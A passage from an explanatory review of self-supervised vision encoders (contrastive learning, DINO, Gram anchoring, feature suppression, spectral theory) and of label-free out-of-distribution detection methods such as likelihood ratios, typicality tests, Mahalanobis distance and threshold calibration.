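Each row of X_S holds the student's features for one patch, and each row of X_G holds the earlier network's. The features can change as long as the pattern of similarities between patches stays the same. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps, even when the researchers applied the method only after a million steps of ordinary training.

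But similar patterns don't guarantee that all local information survives. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tests separately whether features can match the same spot across two views and whether they preserve a patch's visual appearance. One variant of Gram anchoring used an original DINO model as its reference. In a mid-sized network, this variant greatly improved matching, but its effects on preserving appearance were small and mixed. In a larger network, it helped the deep layers preserve appearance but didn't consistently improve matching.

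### Filling in hidden parts and predicting what comes next

Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. BERT, an early language model, filled in missing words. Masked autoencoders do the same with image patches, usually by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. To fill in the hidden front of a tuk-tuk, a network needs some representation of its shape, colour and surroundings, so this task can preserve details that a contrastive task would discard.

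But each pixel counts equally in the loss, so a large patch of road can affect it more than a small unfamiliar object. Training also does little to make the model represent details that can't be predicted from the visible part of the image. Van den Oord and his co-authors argued that reconstructing every detail of an image wastes much of a model's capacity. Later methods therefore predict the features of the hidden part instead of its pixels. According to Siméoni and colleagues, this produces more powerful, higher-level features. DINOv3 combines this approach with self-distillation, so the student sees an image with patches missing and has to match the teacher's features for those patches.

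Next-token prediction is the standard way to train large language models. A token is a word or part of one, and the loss adds up the model's surprise at each token given those before it:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Given "The tuk-tuk driver asked for fifty", a model that links tuk-tuks with India will put more probability on "rupees" as the next word. Training on this task can reward a model for learning grammar, facts or tone, if they help it predict later text. There is little reward for learning a fact that almost never affects what comes next, and very rare subjects contribute little to the total training loss.

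What a model learns also depends on how far ahead it must predict. In the speech experiment, speech sounds could be identified 28.5% of the time from the features of a network that predicted only two steps (20 milliseconds) ahead, barely better than the 27.6% for an untrained network. Predicting twelve steps ahead raised this to 64.6%. Neighbouring moments of sound are so alike that a model can predict the next one without representing what the person is saying. The next word of a text is usually much harder to guess from the previous word alone, which may partly explain why a task as simple as predicting the next word works so well for language.

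### What image changes teach a model to ignore

Contrastive learning and self-distillation both depend on augmentations, the random changes that produce different copies of an image. These changes determine what the model should ignore. If one copy is yellow and the other is green, a feature that records the colour makes the two harder to match.

SimCLR needed colour distortion because crops from the same photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, so a model could match them by colour alone. Chen and his co-authors showed that a simple count of pixel intensities was enough to tell photographs apart. Distorting the colours makes this method unreliable. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the features rose from 59.6% with very mild colour changes to 63.2% with strong ones. The same change reduced the accuracy of a label-trained network from 77.0% to 75.7%, since training with labels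 already required it to learn more than colour.

Models are much more accurate when trained with both colour changes and cropping than with colour changes alone. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites an accuracy of 56.3% for the two together and 18.8% for colour changes alone. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) uses crops that cover anywhere from 8% to 100% of the image, so two copies of the same image may show quite different parts of an object.

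Whether a model can safely ignore colour depends on the task. A model that labels cars should probably ignore it, but colour may be the main clue for identifying an unfamiliar insect. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that changing the colours of training images helped somewhat with classifying images of the northern lights, but made the features worse for clustering and other uses, so the researchers left these changes out. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tumours, uses Gram anchoring with a reference network that receives each image without colour changes, which gives a cleaner target.

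The encoder may retain more information than we would expect from the augmentations, because developers discard the projection head after training. Chen et al. trained a SimCLR model with augmentations that included rotations, noise and an edge filter, then tested whether a small network could tell from the features which changes an image had undergone.

| What the small network had to identify | Guessing | From the encoder | From the projection head |
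| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Clean or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The projection head retained almost no information about the rotation, while the encoder, one layer earlier, still retained much of it. This seems to conflict with the finding that DINOv2 could barely detect corrupted images, but both the models and the tests were different. The small network, like the oracle of Li and colleagues, was given examples of what it had to detect, whereas a novelty score is computed without them.

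### Easy features that crowd out harder ones

Even with good augmentations, the copies of an image share many features, and the network may solve the task using only the easiest ones. Researchers call this feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using images whose competing features they could control.

One set of experiments used images of two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. The first digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, and the second was larger in each successive experiment. The test was how well a linear classifier could read a 20-by-20 digit from the model's features.

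| Size of the second digit, in pixels | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 × 40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network scores about 17%, so at τ = 0.2 SimCLR eventually learned almost nothing about the small digit because of the large one. SimCLR coped well with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects wasn't the problem in itself. The comparison favours labels, because they presumably covered both digits. Cityscapes has no label for a tuk-tuk, so labels wouldn't have stopped a model from overlooking one. The result is still a concern for street scenes, where an unfamiliar object is often small and beside a large familiar one.

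Another experiment added a random number to each image as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Both copies of the image carried the same number, which augmentation did not change. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning anything useful about the picture itself. This makes sense because the task is to match the copies, and a 14-bit number would almost be enough to identify each image in SimCLR's largest batch. Chen, Luo and Li found that the batch size would have to grow exponentially with the number of bits to compensate. The extra channels had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its whole input rather than only identify the image.

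The researchers acknowledge that their images, which have random numbers added, are not fully realistic, but a watermark or a mark on the lens could play a similar role in real photographs. They mainly tested methods with explicit negatives. Preliminary tests of BYOL, which has none, showed the same problem, and they expected it in methods based on clustering too. It is therefore reasonable to worry about the same problem in the DINO family, which they did not test.

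Better optimisation would not guarantee that a contrastive encoder keeps every feature. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that one encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing a feature completely, and another can reach the same loss while preserving it. This is possible because, with very many negatives, the loss is lowest when copies of the same image have identical features and the features of different images are spread evenly over all possible directions. If one attribute is rich enough to produce that even spread alone, adding a second cannot lower the loss further. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent and that each is as rich as the whole feature space, which is unlikely to hold for something like colour. It shows that suppression is possible at the lowest loss, but not how often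 it happens.

Their experiments suggest that it isn't rare. They trained 33 encoders on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Lowering the temperature or using harder negatives made encoders better at shape and texture but made them worse at colour.

The earlier speech experiment seems to include another example. When the negatives came from a mix of speakers and never from the same recording, the features identified speech sounds 57.3% of the time. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker, this rose to 64.6%, probably because the network could no longer find the right answer by recognising the voice.

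Robinson and colleagues propose making the matching task harder in a way that adapts to the network. Their method slightly lowers the partner's similarity and raises that of every negative, which weakens whatever features the network currently relies on. They train on this version and the ordinary one together. On the artificial images, this improved how well the features captured colour, shape and texture, all at once. The gains on real data were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and the features explained 0.62 of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 0.57.

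Models trained on images with captions also have this problem. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites evidence that CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, gives unreasonably similar features to some images with different meanings. As a remedy, the paper proposes training in stages, with each stage learning features that the earlier ones missed.

### What contrastive learning recovers in theory

A theory of contrastive learning has to explain why training a model to match copies of the same photograph also leads it to group different photographs of the same kind of thing. Earlier theories assumed that two copies are independent once you know their class. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) rejects this assumption as unrealistic, because two crops of one photograph share far more than their class.

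Haochen (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Unlabeled Data*, explains his team's alternative, which uses a graph with a point for every altered copy of every possible image. A line joins two points if they could be copies of the same photograph, and is weighted by the probability that they are. Two French bulldogs in different poses have almost no direct connection, but many possible photographs lie between them, so a chain of small steps connects one to the other. Very few chains connect a bulldog to a cruise ship.

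Spectral clustering is a standard method for finding such loosely connected groups in a graph, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes its connections. Nobody could write down this matrix for all possible images. Haochen's team showed that a network can learn the eigenvectors indirectly, up to a scaling of each point, by minimising a variant of the contrastive loss:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x₊)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x₋))²]

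Here f(x) is the list of features for a copy x, x₊ is another copy of the same photograph, x₋ is a random copy and E is an average. The first term rewards similar features in matching copies, and the second penalises any overlap between the features of random pairs.

Suppose dogs, cars and tuk-tuks form three separate groups in the graph. If the network gives each group its own direction, with features of the right length, each group lowers the loss by 1 and the total is −3. If it puts cars and tuk-tuks in the same direction, the lowest possible total is −2. Minimising the loss therefore gives tuk-tuks their own direction without anyone labelling them, and a linear classifier can later separate them from cars. In this ideal case it doesn't matter how rare tuk-tuks are, although the features of a rare group have to be longer. SimCLR uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the point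 about rarity doesn't carry over to it directly.

The general theorem says that if the graph has k nearly separate groups and each belongs to a single class, a linear classifier on the best features will make few errors. It relies on several assumptions:

- The network minimises the loss over all possible images, not just a sample.
- It is flexible enough to represent the solution.
- The augmentations rarely connect images from different classes.

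The last of these is probably the hardest to satisfy for similar objects. A tight crop of a windscreen could come from a car or a tuk-tuk, and every such crop strengthens the connection between the two groups. Some distinctions may also disappear if there are more groups than features, because the network can't give each group its own direction. This helps to reconcile the theorem with feature suppression, because the theorem covers only classes that the features can represent separately and that the augmentations keep apart.

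The special loss performs about as well as the usual ones. After a short training run on ImageNet, a linear classifier on its features reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR. Tan, Zhang and colleagues later proved in *Contrastive Learning is Spectral Clustering on Similarity Graph* (2024) that the standard InfoNCE loss is also equivalent to spectral clustering, and extended the analysis to CLIP.

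The graph describes only the pretraining data, which limits what the theorem implies about novel inputs. If that data contains no tuk-tuks, there is no tuk-tuk group to recover, and the theorem gives no reason to expect separate features for them.

### What goes into current pretraining sets

The largest encoders train on a selection of the available images. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. They computed features for the images with the previous model, DINOv2, and used these to group the images into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. They sampled evenly across the clusters so that common subjects would not dominate. This left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool.

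The training data also included images from the pool that resemble those in chosen public datasets, and public datasets themselves, including ImageNet and a large collection of street photographs. A tenth of the training steps used only ImageNet images, without their labels. This overlap with common test sets makes it harder to claim that a test image is new to the model.

The selection improved the features considerably. The researchers trained a model on each version of the data for 200,000 steps and compared the results.

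| Training data | ImageNet, linear classifier | ObjectNet | iNaturalist species | Retrieving Paris landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Selected by similarity to public datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The score on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects, hardly changed, while the score on iNaturalist's wildlife rose by 17 points. Balancing alone accounts for 11 of those points, which suggests that the raw pool contained useful images of wildlife but that images of more common subjects far outnumbered them. These were short runs, so the table can't show whether training on the raw pool would eventually do as well. But even the main run, with a million steps of 4,096 images each, used only about 4 billion images, too few to cover the raw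 pool once. Developers who follow Dietterich's advice to train on all the data we can find must therefore still decide which data to use and how often.

DINOv2 relied more directly on existing datasets than DINOv3. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how its developers built a set of 142 million images by starting from collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks and searching 1.2 billion web images for similar ones. They measured similarity with an encoder trained without labels on a large version of ImageNet. So although DINOv2 never trained on labels, people had collected many of its starting images to fill a list of categories. Those categories also had some influence on DINOv3, because its developers used DINOv2's features to cluster images. If DINOv2 gave two kinds of object nearly the same features, they would land in the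 same cluster, and balanced sampling could not ensure that both were well represented. According to the same paper, automated selection from unverified sources could also let an attacker plant harmful images.

Newer encoders still follow this approach. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses smaller versions of DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline, and *HERO* combines DINO's losses with Gram anchoring. The main alternative is to train on images with captions. Siméoni and colleagues note that two leading encoders trained this way each used more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Captions are a loose form of label, so training on them still partly encourages a model to represent only what people choose to mention.

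Balanced sampling can raise the share of rare subjects in the training data, but it can't add subjects that are missing from the pool. Tuk-tuks are probably common on Instagram, but close-up photographs of the insects in Dietterich's stream samples are probably scarce.

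## How is a warning computed from a pretrained model?

One way to detect novel inputs without labels is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data, and flag any input to which it assigns a low probability. For images, the model usually computes a density, or probability per unit of volume. Researchers call this density the likelihood and use its negative logarithm, −log p(x), as the novelty score.

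Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They concentrated on Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training makes these lists resemble random draws from a bell curve, and the density of an image is then:

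log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the bell curve, and the second measures how much f stretches the space around x.

The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which means a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

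A model trained on photographs of clothing also gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour got the highest density.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.055 when SVHN images were the novel inputs. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.945. But when they trained Glow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.991, and reversing the score would lower it to 0.009. A developer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like can't know whether to reverse the score.

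### Why a novel image can have a high density

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem partly to contrast. SVHN images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their variance is between 11% and 21% lower in each colour channel. If q is the distribution of the novel images and p\* that of the training images, and both have the same mean, the gap in average log-density is approximately:

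E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*))

Here Σ_q and Σ_p\* describe how much the pixels vary in each set, and H is the curvature of the model's log-density at the mean. This curvature is negative for a simplified Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, so less variation means a higher density, whatever the images show. The formula also predicts that greying an image will raise its density, and greying did raise it when tested.

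An input can have a high density and still be atypical. In a standard Gaussian (a bell curve) with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre and falls with distance r in proportion to exp(−r²/2). Each coordinate has an average square of 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 1,000. The distance itself is therefore about √1000, or 31.6, and almost every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre. The density there is about e⁵⁰⁰ times lower than at the centre, but this shell has so much more volume than the region near the centre that it holds almost all the probability. Researchers call the shell the typical set.

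In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that images of house numbers (SVHN) are in a similar position. This would explain why Glow, after training on CIFAR-10, never generated images that looked like SVHN even though it gave SVHN a higher density than CIFAR-10. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the same mismatch between a model's typical set and its regions of high density.

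Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the model is wrong. If house numbers had a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, the source of CIFAR-10 could in principle produce them. It seems much more likely that it never would, so their true density should be zero.

They also consider it arbitrary to treat everything outside the typical set as novel. Suppose we repeatedly toss a coin that has a 75% chance of landing heads. The typical set contains the sequences with about 75% heads, so it leaves out the all-heads sequence, even though that is the most probable single sequence. If we replace one sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. Most people would still find all heads suspicious, but probably because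 they can think of another source that would produce it, such as a two-headed coin.

A very small error in the model can cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million possible ordinary inputs, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 novel inputs with a true probability of zero. Suppose the model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the novel inputs. Each novel input now has a probability of one in a million and each ordinary one has 0.99 in a million, so every novel input looks more familiar than every ordinary one. Yet the model's average loss on ordinary inputs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255, and 99% of its samples are still ordinary. Something similar could happen with images, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

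Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model may not be enough to detect novel inputs, because density depends on how we represent the data. For example, suppose squares have sides between 0 and 2 metres, with every length equally likely. Squares with sides of 0.5 and 1.5 metres have the same density if we describe them by side length, but the smaller has three times the density of the larger if we describe them by area. Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero under any such change, so a perfect model could still detect inputs that the ordinary source never produces. This depends on the ordinary and novel sources having no possible inputs in common, which they admit nobody can test.

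Kirichenko and colleagues explain why the errors favour smooth images in particular. A flow such as Glow is built from coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of its input values, x_a, unchanged and uses them to transform the rest, x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

Here s and t are the outputs of a small network. The values of s add to the log-likelihood, so training encourages large values. But a large s also magnifies y_b, which lowers the density of z unless −t(x_a) is close to x_b. The likelihood is therefore high whenever a layer can predict some pixels from the others.

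Neighbouring pixels are often enough to predict a pixel, especially in images with large patches of one colour, such as photos of house numbers. The layers of a flow trained only on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits accurately. When the researchers restricted the capacity of the small networks, making it harder for them to copy local detail, the flow gave clothing a higher density than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

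This fits well with Zhang and colleagues' account. A small error is enough to reverse the ranking, and the way flows predict pixels determines which images benefit from it.

### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

If densities can be suspiciously high as well as low, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test does this for a batch of M inputs. It compares their average negative log-likelihood with H, the average on the training set, and flags the batch if:

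| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of ordinary batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, even when each batch contained 150 images. A different model, trained on clothing, gave images of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test missed nearly all the letters. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely ordinary or entirely novel.

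Another fix is to divide out the part of the likelihood that comes from features unrelated to whether an input is novel. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to identify bacteria from their DNA, where an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unknown species. A generative model's likelihood alone separated known from new bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria but isn't enough to identify them.

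They therefore trained a second, "background" model on copies of the sequences in which a program had replaced random letters, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns but largely preserves the overall mix of letters. The score is:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If an input is probable only because of its mix of letters, both terms are high and largely cancel. A low ratio suggests the input is novel. The method assumes that the background and the meaningful patterns are independent, and that both models capture the background equally well.

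Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio as a principled method. If we knew the distribution of the novel inputs, the best possible test would compare each input's probability under that distribution with its probability under the training distribution. They treat the background model as a stand-in for this unknown distribution. Other stand-ins include an image compressor, which assigns higher probability to images that compress well, and a generative model trained on general photographs. Using the likelihood alone also fits this framework, because it amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible images.

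The choice of stand-in matters because no test works against every kind of novelty, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove. In their example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve in two dimensions. If we move each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, the distribution of densities stays exactly the same. A likelihood test can't detect the change, even though it is obvious on a plot. A developer using a likelihood ratio must therefore decide what counts as background. The developer must also train a model of that background, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

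Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) collected results for many of these methods in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. The table shows the AUROC when CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. Density of states combines several statistics from a generative model and flags images where that combination is rare. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

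| Score computed from pixels | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 |

The likelihood ratio did even worse on SVHN than the plain diffusion likelihood. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that the ratio significantly improved detection on images. The difference probably comes from the choice of generative model and background. Typicality and density of states avoid the reversal on SVHN, but all four methods are close to guessing on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test.

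### Replacing pixels with features

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a flow on features from an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet with labels, instead of on pixels. The AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Each image still had 1,792 features, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so a large number of dimensions can't be the whole reason for the failure on pixels, and what the values represent matters more.

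Once an encoder φ has turned an image into features z = φ(x), simpler scores than a flow may be enough. Nearest-neighbour distance is the simplest. The developer stores the features of many ordinary inputs, and the score is the distance from z to the k-th closest of them:

S(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd image in the stored set could make a novel input look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk. The score needs no labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to store the features and search them for every input.

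*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared scores on 12 pretrained image models and five sets of novel images. It measured the share of novel images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR@95). The average was 40.1% for nearest neighbours, which uses the features directly, compared with 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability and 53.0% for the maximum logit.

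### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every feature equally, although some vary much more than others among familiar inputs. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. In its class-conditional form, the developer computes the average features μ_c of each known class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages and is the same for every class. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

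S_class(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

To score an input against a class mean when the features are uncorrelated, we square the difference in each feature, divide it by that feature's variance and add up the results. Suppose there is one class with its mean at (0, 0), and its two features have variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is half as far from the mean but looks much more novel, with a score four times as high. This would make sense if the first feature recorded a car's colour and the second its outline, because cars come in many colours but have similar outlines.

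When features are correlated, the same calculation is done along the directions in which the data vary independently. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and aᵢ is the squared distance from the class mean along it, the score is the sum of aᵢ/λᵢ. A given distance therefore adds more to the score along a low-variance direction, even if that direction contains mostly noise. Janiak and colleagues found that one model detected novel images best using mainly its low-variance directions, while others needed either a few high-variance directions or nearly all directions. This is related to the problem of irrelevant features that Li and colleagues described.

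The label-free version treats all ordinary inputs as a single group, with one mean μ and one covariance:

S_free(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ (Σ₀ + λI)⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ₀ is the covariance of all the features around the overall mean. The small constant λ, which Barkley and colleagues set to 0.0001, prevents division by a variance close to zero. Using one group makes the score suitable for data without class labels, but it ignores gaps between the classes. The relative version, which again needs labels, subtracts the single-group distance from the distance to each class:

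S_rel(z) = min_c [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ)]

A small example shows how the three can disagree. Suppose the known classes are cars and motorcycles, in equal numbers. The first feature is 3 on average for cars and −3 for motorcycles, and the second records the lighting and averages 0 for both. Each has a variance of 1 within a class. Over the whole set, the first feature has a variance of 10, because the two classes are far apart, and the second still has a variance of 1. With λ left out, the scores are:

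| Image | Features | Class-conditional | Label-free | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary car | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Car in strange light | (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| Tuk-tuk | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The tuk-tuk is halfway between a car and a motorcycle, so the label-free score rates it as the most familiar of the three. The class-conditional score flags the tuk-tuk but rates the strangely lit car as even more novel. Only the relative score rates the tuk-tuk as the most novel, because the lighting adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out. For the same reason, the relative score does not detect the change in lighting. It suits a developer who wants to detect novel classes and trusts the classifier under covariate shift. It would also fail to detect a novel object that differed from cars only in a feature that varies equally within and across the known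 classes.

The relative score beat the class-conditional one in most of Janiak and colleagues' comparisons, with the largest gains for pretrained models without ImageNet fine-tuning. The label-free score's weakness may matter less in a good encoder with hundreds of features, since a tuk-tuk will probably also differ from cars and motorcycles on features where those two are alike. Barkley and colleagues applied this score to features from a frozen DINOv3 encoder and reached an AUROC of 0.983 on SVHN and 0.970 on CIFAR-100.

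The length of the feature list also affects these distances, as it can vary a lot between images for reasons that have little to do with their content. Janiak and colleagues rescale the features before computing any distance:

z′ = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives every image's feature vector the same length. The best value varied between models and datasets. One proposal is to choose β from ordinary data alone, using how tightly each class clusters and how many directions the data vary in locally. Values chosen this way usually worked better than 0 or 1.

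### Slope and curvature

Mahalanobis distance summarises the ordinary data with one overall shape or one shape per class. Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, a label-free method that measures the density's local shape around each input. It first trains a small diffusion model on the features of ordinary inputs. This model estimates the slope of the log-density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), which statisticians call the score. The method then compares the squared slope with the curvature:

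T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z))

For the 1,000-dimensional bell curve, the slope is −z and the curvature is 1,000 everywhere, so the ratio T(z) is the squared distance from the centre divided by 1,000. It is 0 at the centre, about 1 for ordinary samples and 1.6 at a distance of 40. A detector that flags values far from 1 will therefore flag the centre, where the density is highest, as well as points that are too far out.

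Real features don't follow a bell curve, so ordinary values of T aren't necessarily close to 1. ReSCOPED estimates how common each value is among ordinary inputs and gives rarer values a higher novelty score. Computing the exact curvature would be slow with thousands of features, so the method estimates it from a random direction. With features from Qwen3-4B, a language model, the calculation took about 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card.

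The researchers had previously used the same ratio on pixels, where it got an AUROC of 0.477 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With DINOv3 features, it reached 0.969, almost the same as the 0.970 from the label-free Mahalanobis score. The two pipelines differ in some details, but the improvement is so large, and the two feature scores are so close, that the encoder clearly mattered more than the formula here. With weaker encoders, the two scores differed more, and the better one depended on the data.

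### Prediction error as a warning

Self-supervised models that train by prediction can produce a novelty score without any further fitting. A developer lets the model make its prediction and then measures how wrong it was. For a video model that predicts features, the score at time t is:

S(t) = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖

Here ẑₜ is the predicted list of features and zₜ the one computed from what actually happened. Researchers often call this error "surprise".

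Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's prediction error is higher for physically impossible events in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They compared the model's error on pairs of matching videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a video in which an object passes behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts. V-JEPA, a model trained to predict the features of hidden parts of videos, generally had a higher error on the impossible version. Models that predicted pixels were much closer to chance.

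This fits the earlier failure of likelihood on images. PixelCNN, one of the generative models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, predicts each pixel from those before it, and its negative log-likelihood is the sum of its prediction errors. It made smaller errors on house numbers than on the animals and vehicles it was trained on, because the house-number images are smoother and so easier to predict. Predicting features instead of pixels can reduce this problem if the encoder discards fine texture and keeps objects and their movements.

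But familiar events can be hard to predict, and novel ones can be easy. Nobody can predict exactly how leaves will move in the wind, while a tuk-tuk driving steadily along a road may be easy to predict from one frame to the next, even for a model that wasn't trained on videos of tuk-tuks. Matched pairs control for much of this because both videos show nearly the same scene. A deployed system has only one video, so it has to decide whether the prediction error is unusually high without a matched video for comparison.

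### Setting the threshold

To turn any of these scores into a warning, a developer needs a threshold, and ordinary data are enough to set one. The usual method has three steps:

1. Set aside some ordinary inputs and don't use them to train the classifier or fit the score.
2. Compute the novelty score for each of them.
3. Choose a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceed, such as 5% or 1%.

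With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold falls just below the ten highest scores. Ten is so few that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 100,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.94% to 1.06%. Barkley and colleagues use a 1% threshold in a language-model example, where a warning could stop the system before it starts to answer.

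The inputs must be held out because a fitted score is usually lower on the data used to fit it. This difference can be large for Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a developer uses 2,000 images to estimate the mean and covariance of 1,000 features that follow a bell curve. Those images will have an average score of about 1,000, while new images from the same source will average about 2,000. A threshold set on the first group would flag almost every new image. With 50,000 images, the difference shrinks to about 2%.

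Nalisnick and colleagues similarly set a threshold, ε, for batches. They draw many random batches from held-out data, compute how far each batch's average likelihood is from the training average, and choose ε so that 99% of these distances fall below it. The threshold has to be set for a specific batch size because averages over larger batches vary less.

A threshold chosen like this controls only the false-alarm rate, and only while ordinary inputs keep coming from the same source. If the lighting changes or a new camera has different colours, many familiar objects may score above the threshold. The developer also can't tell from the threshold how many novel inputs the system will miss, because that depends on what those inputs are. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* adds that distance scores give a single number for each input, with no estimate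 of how uncertain that number is.

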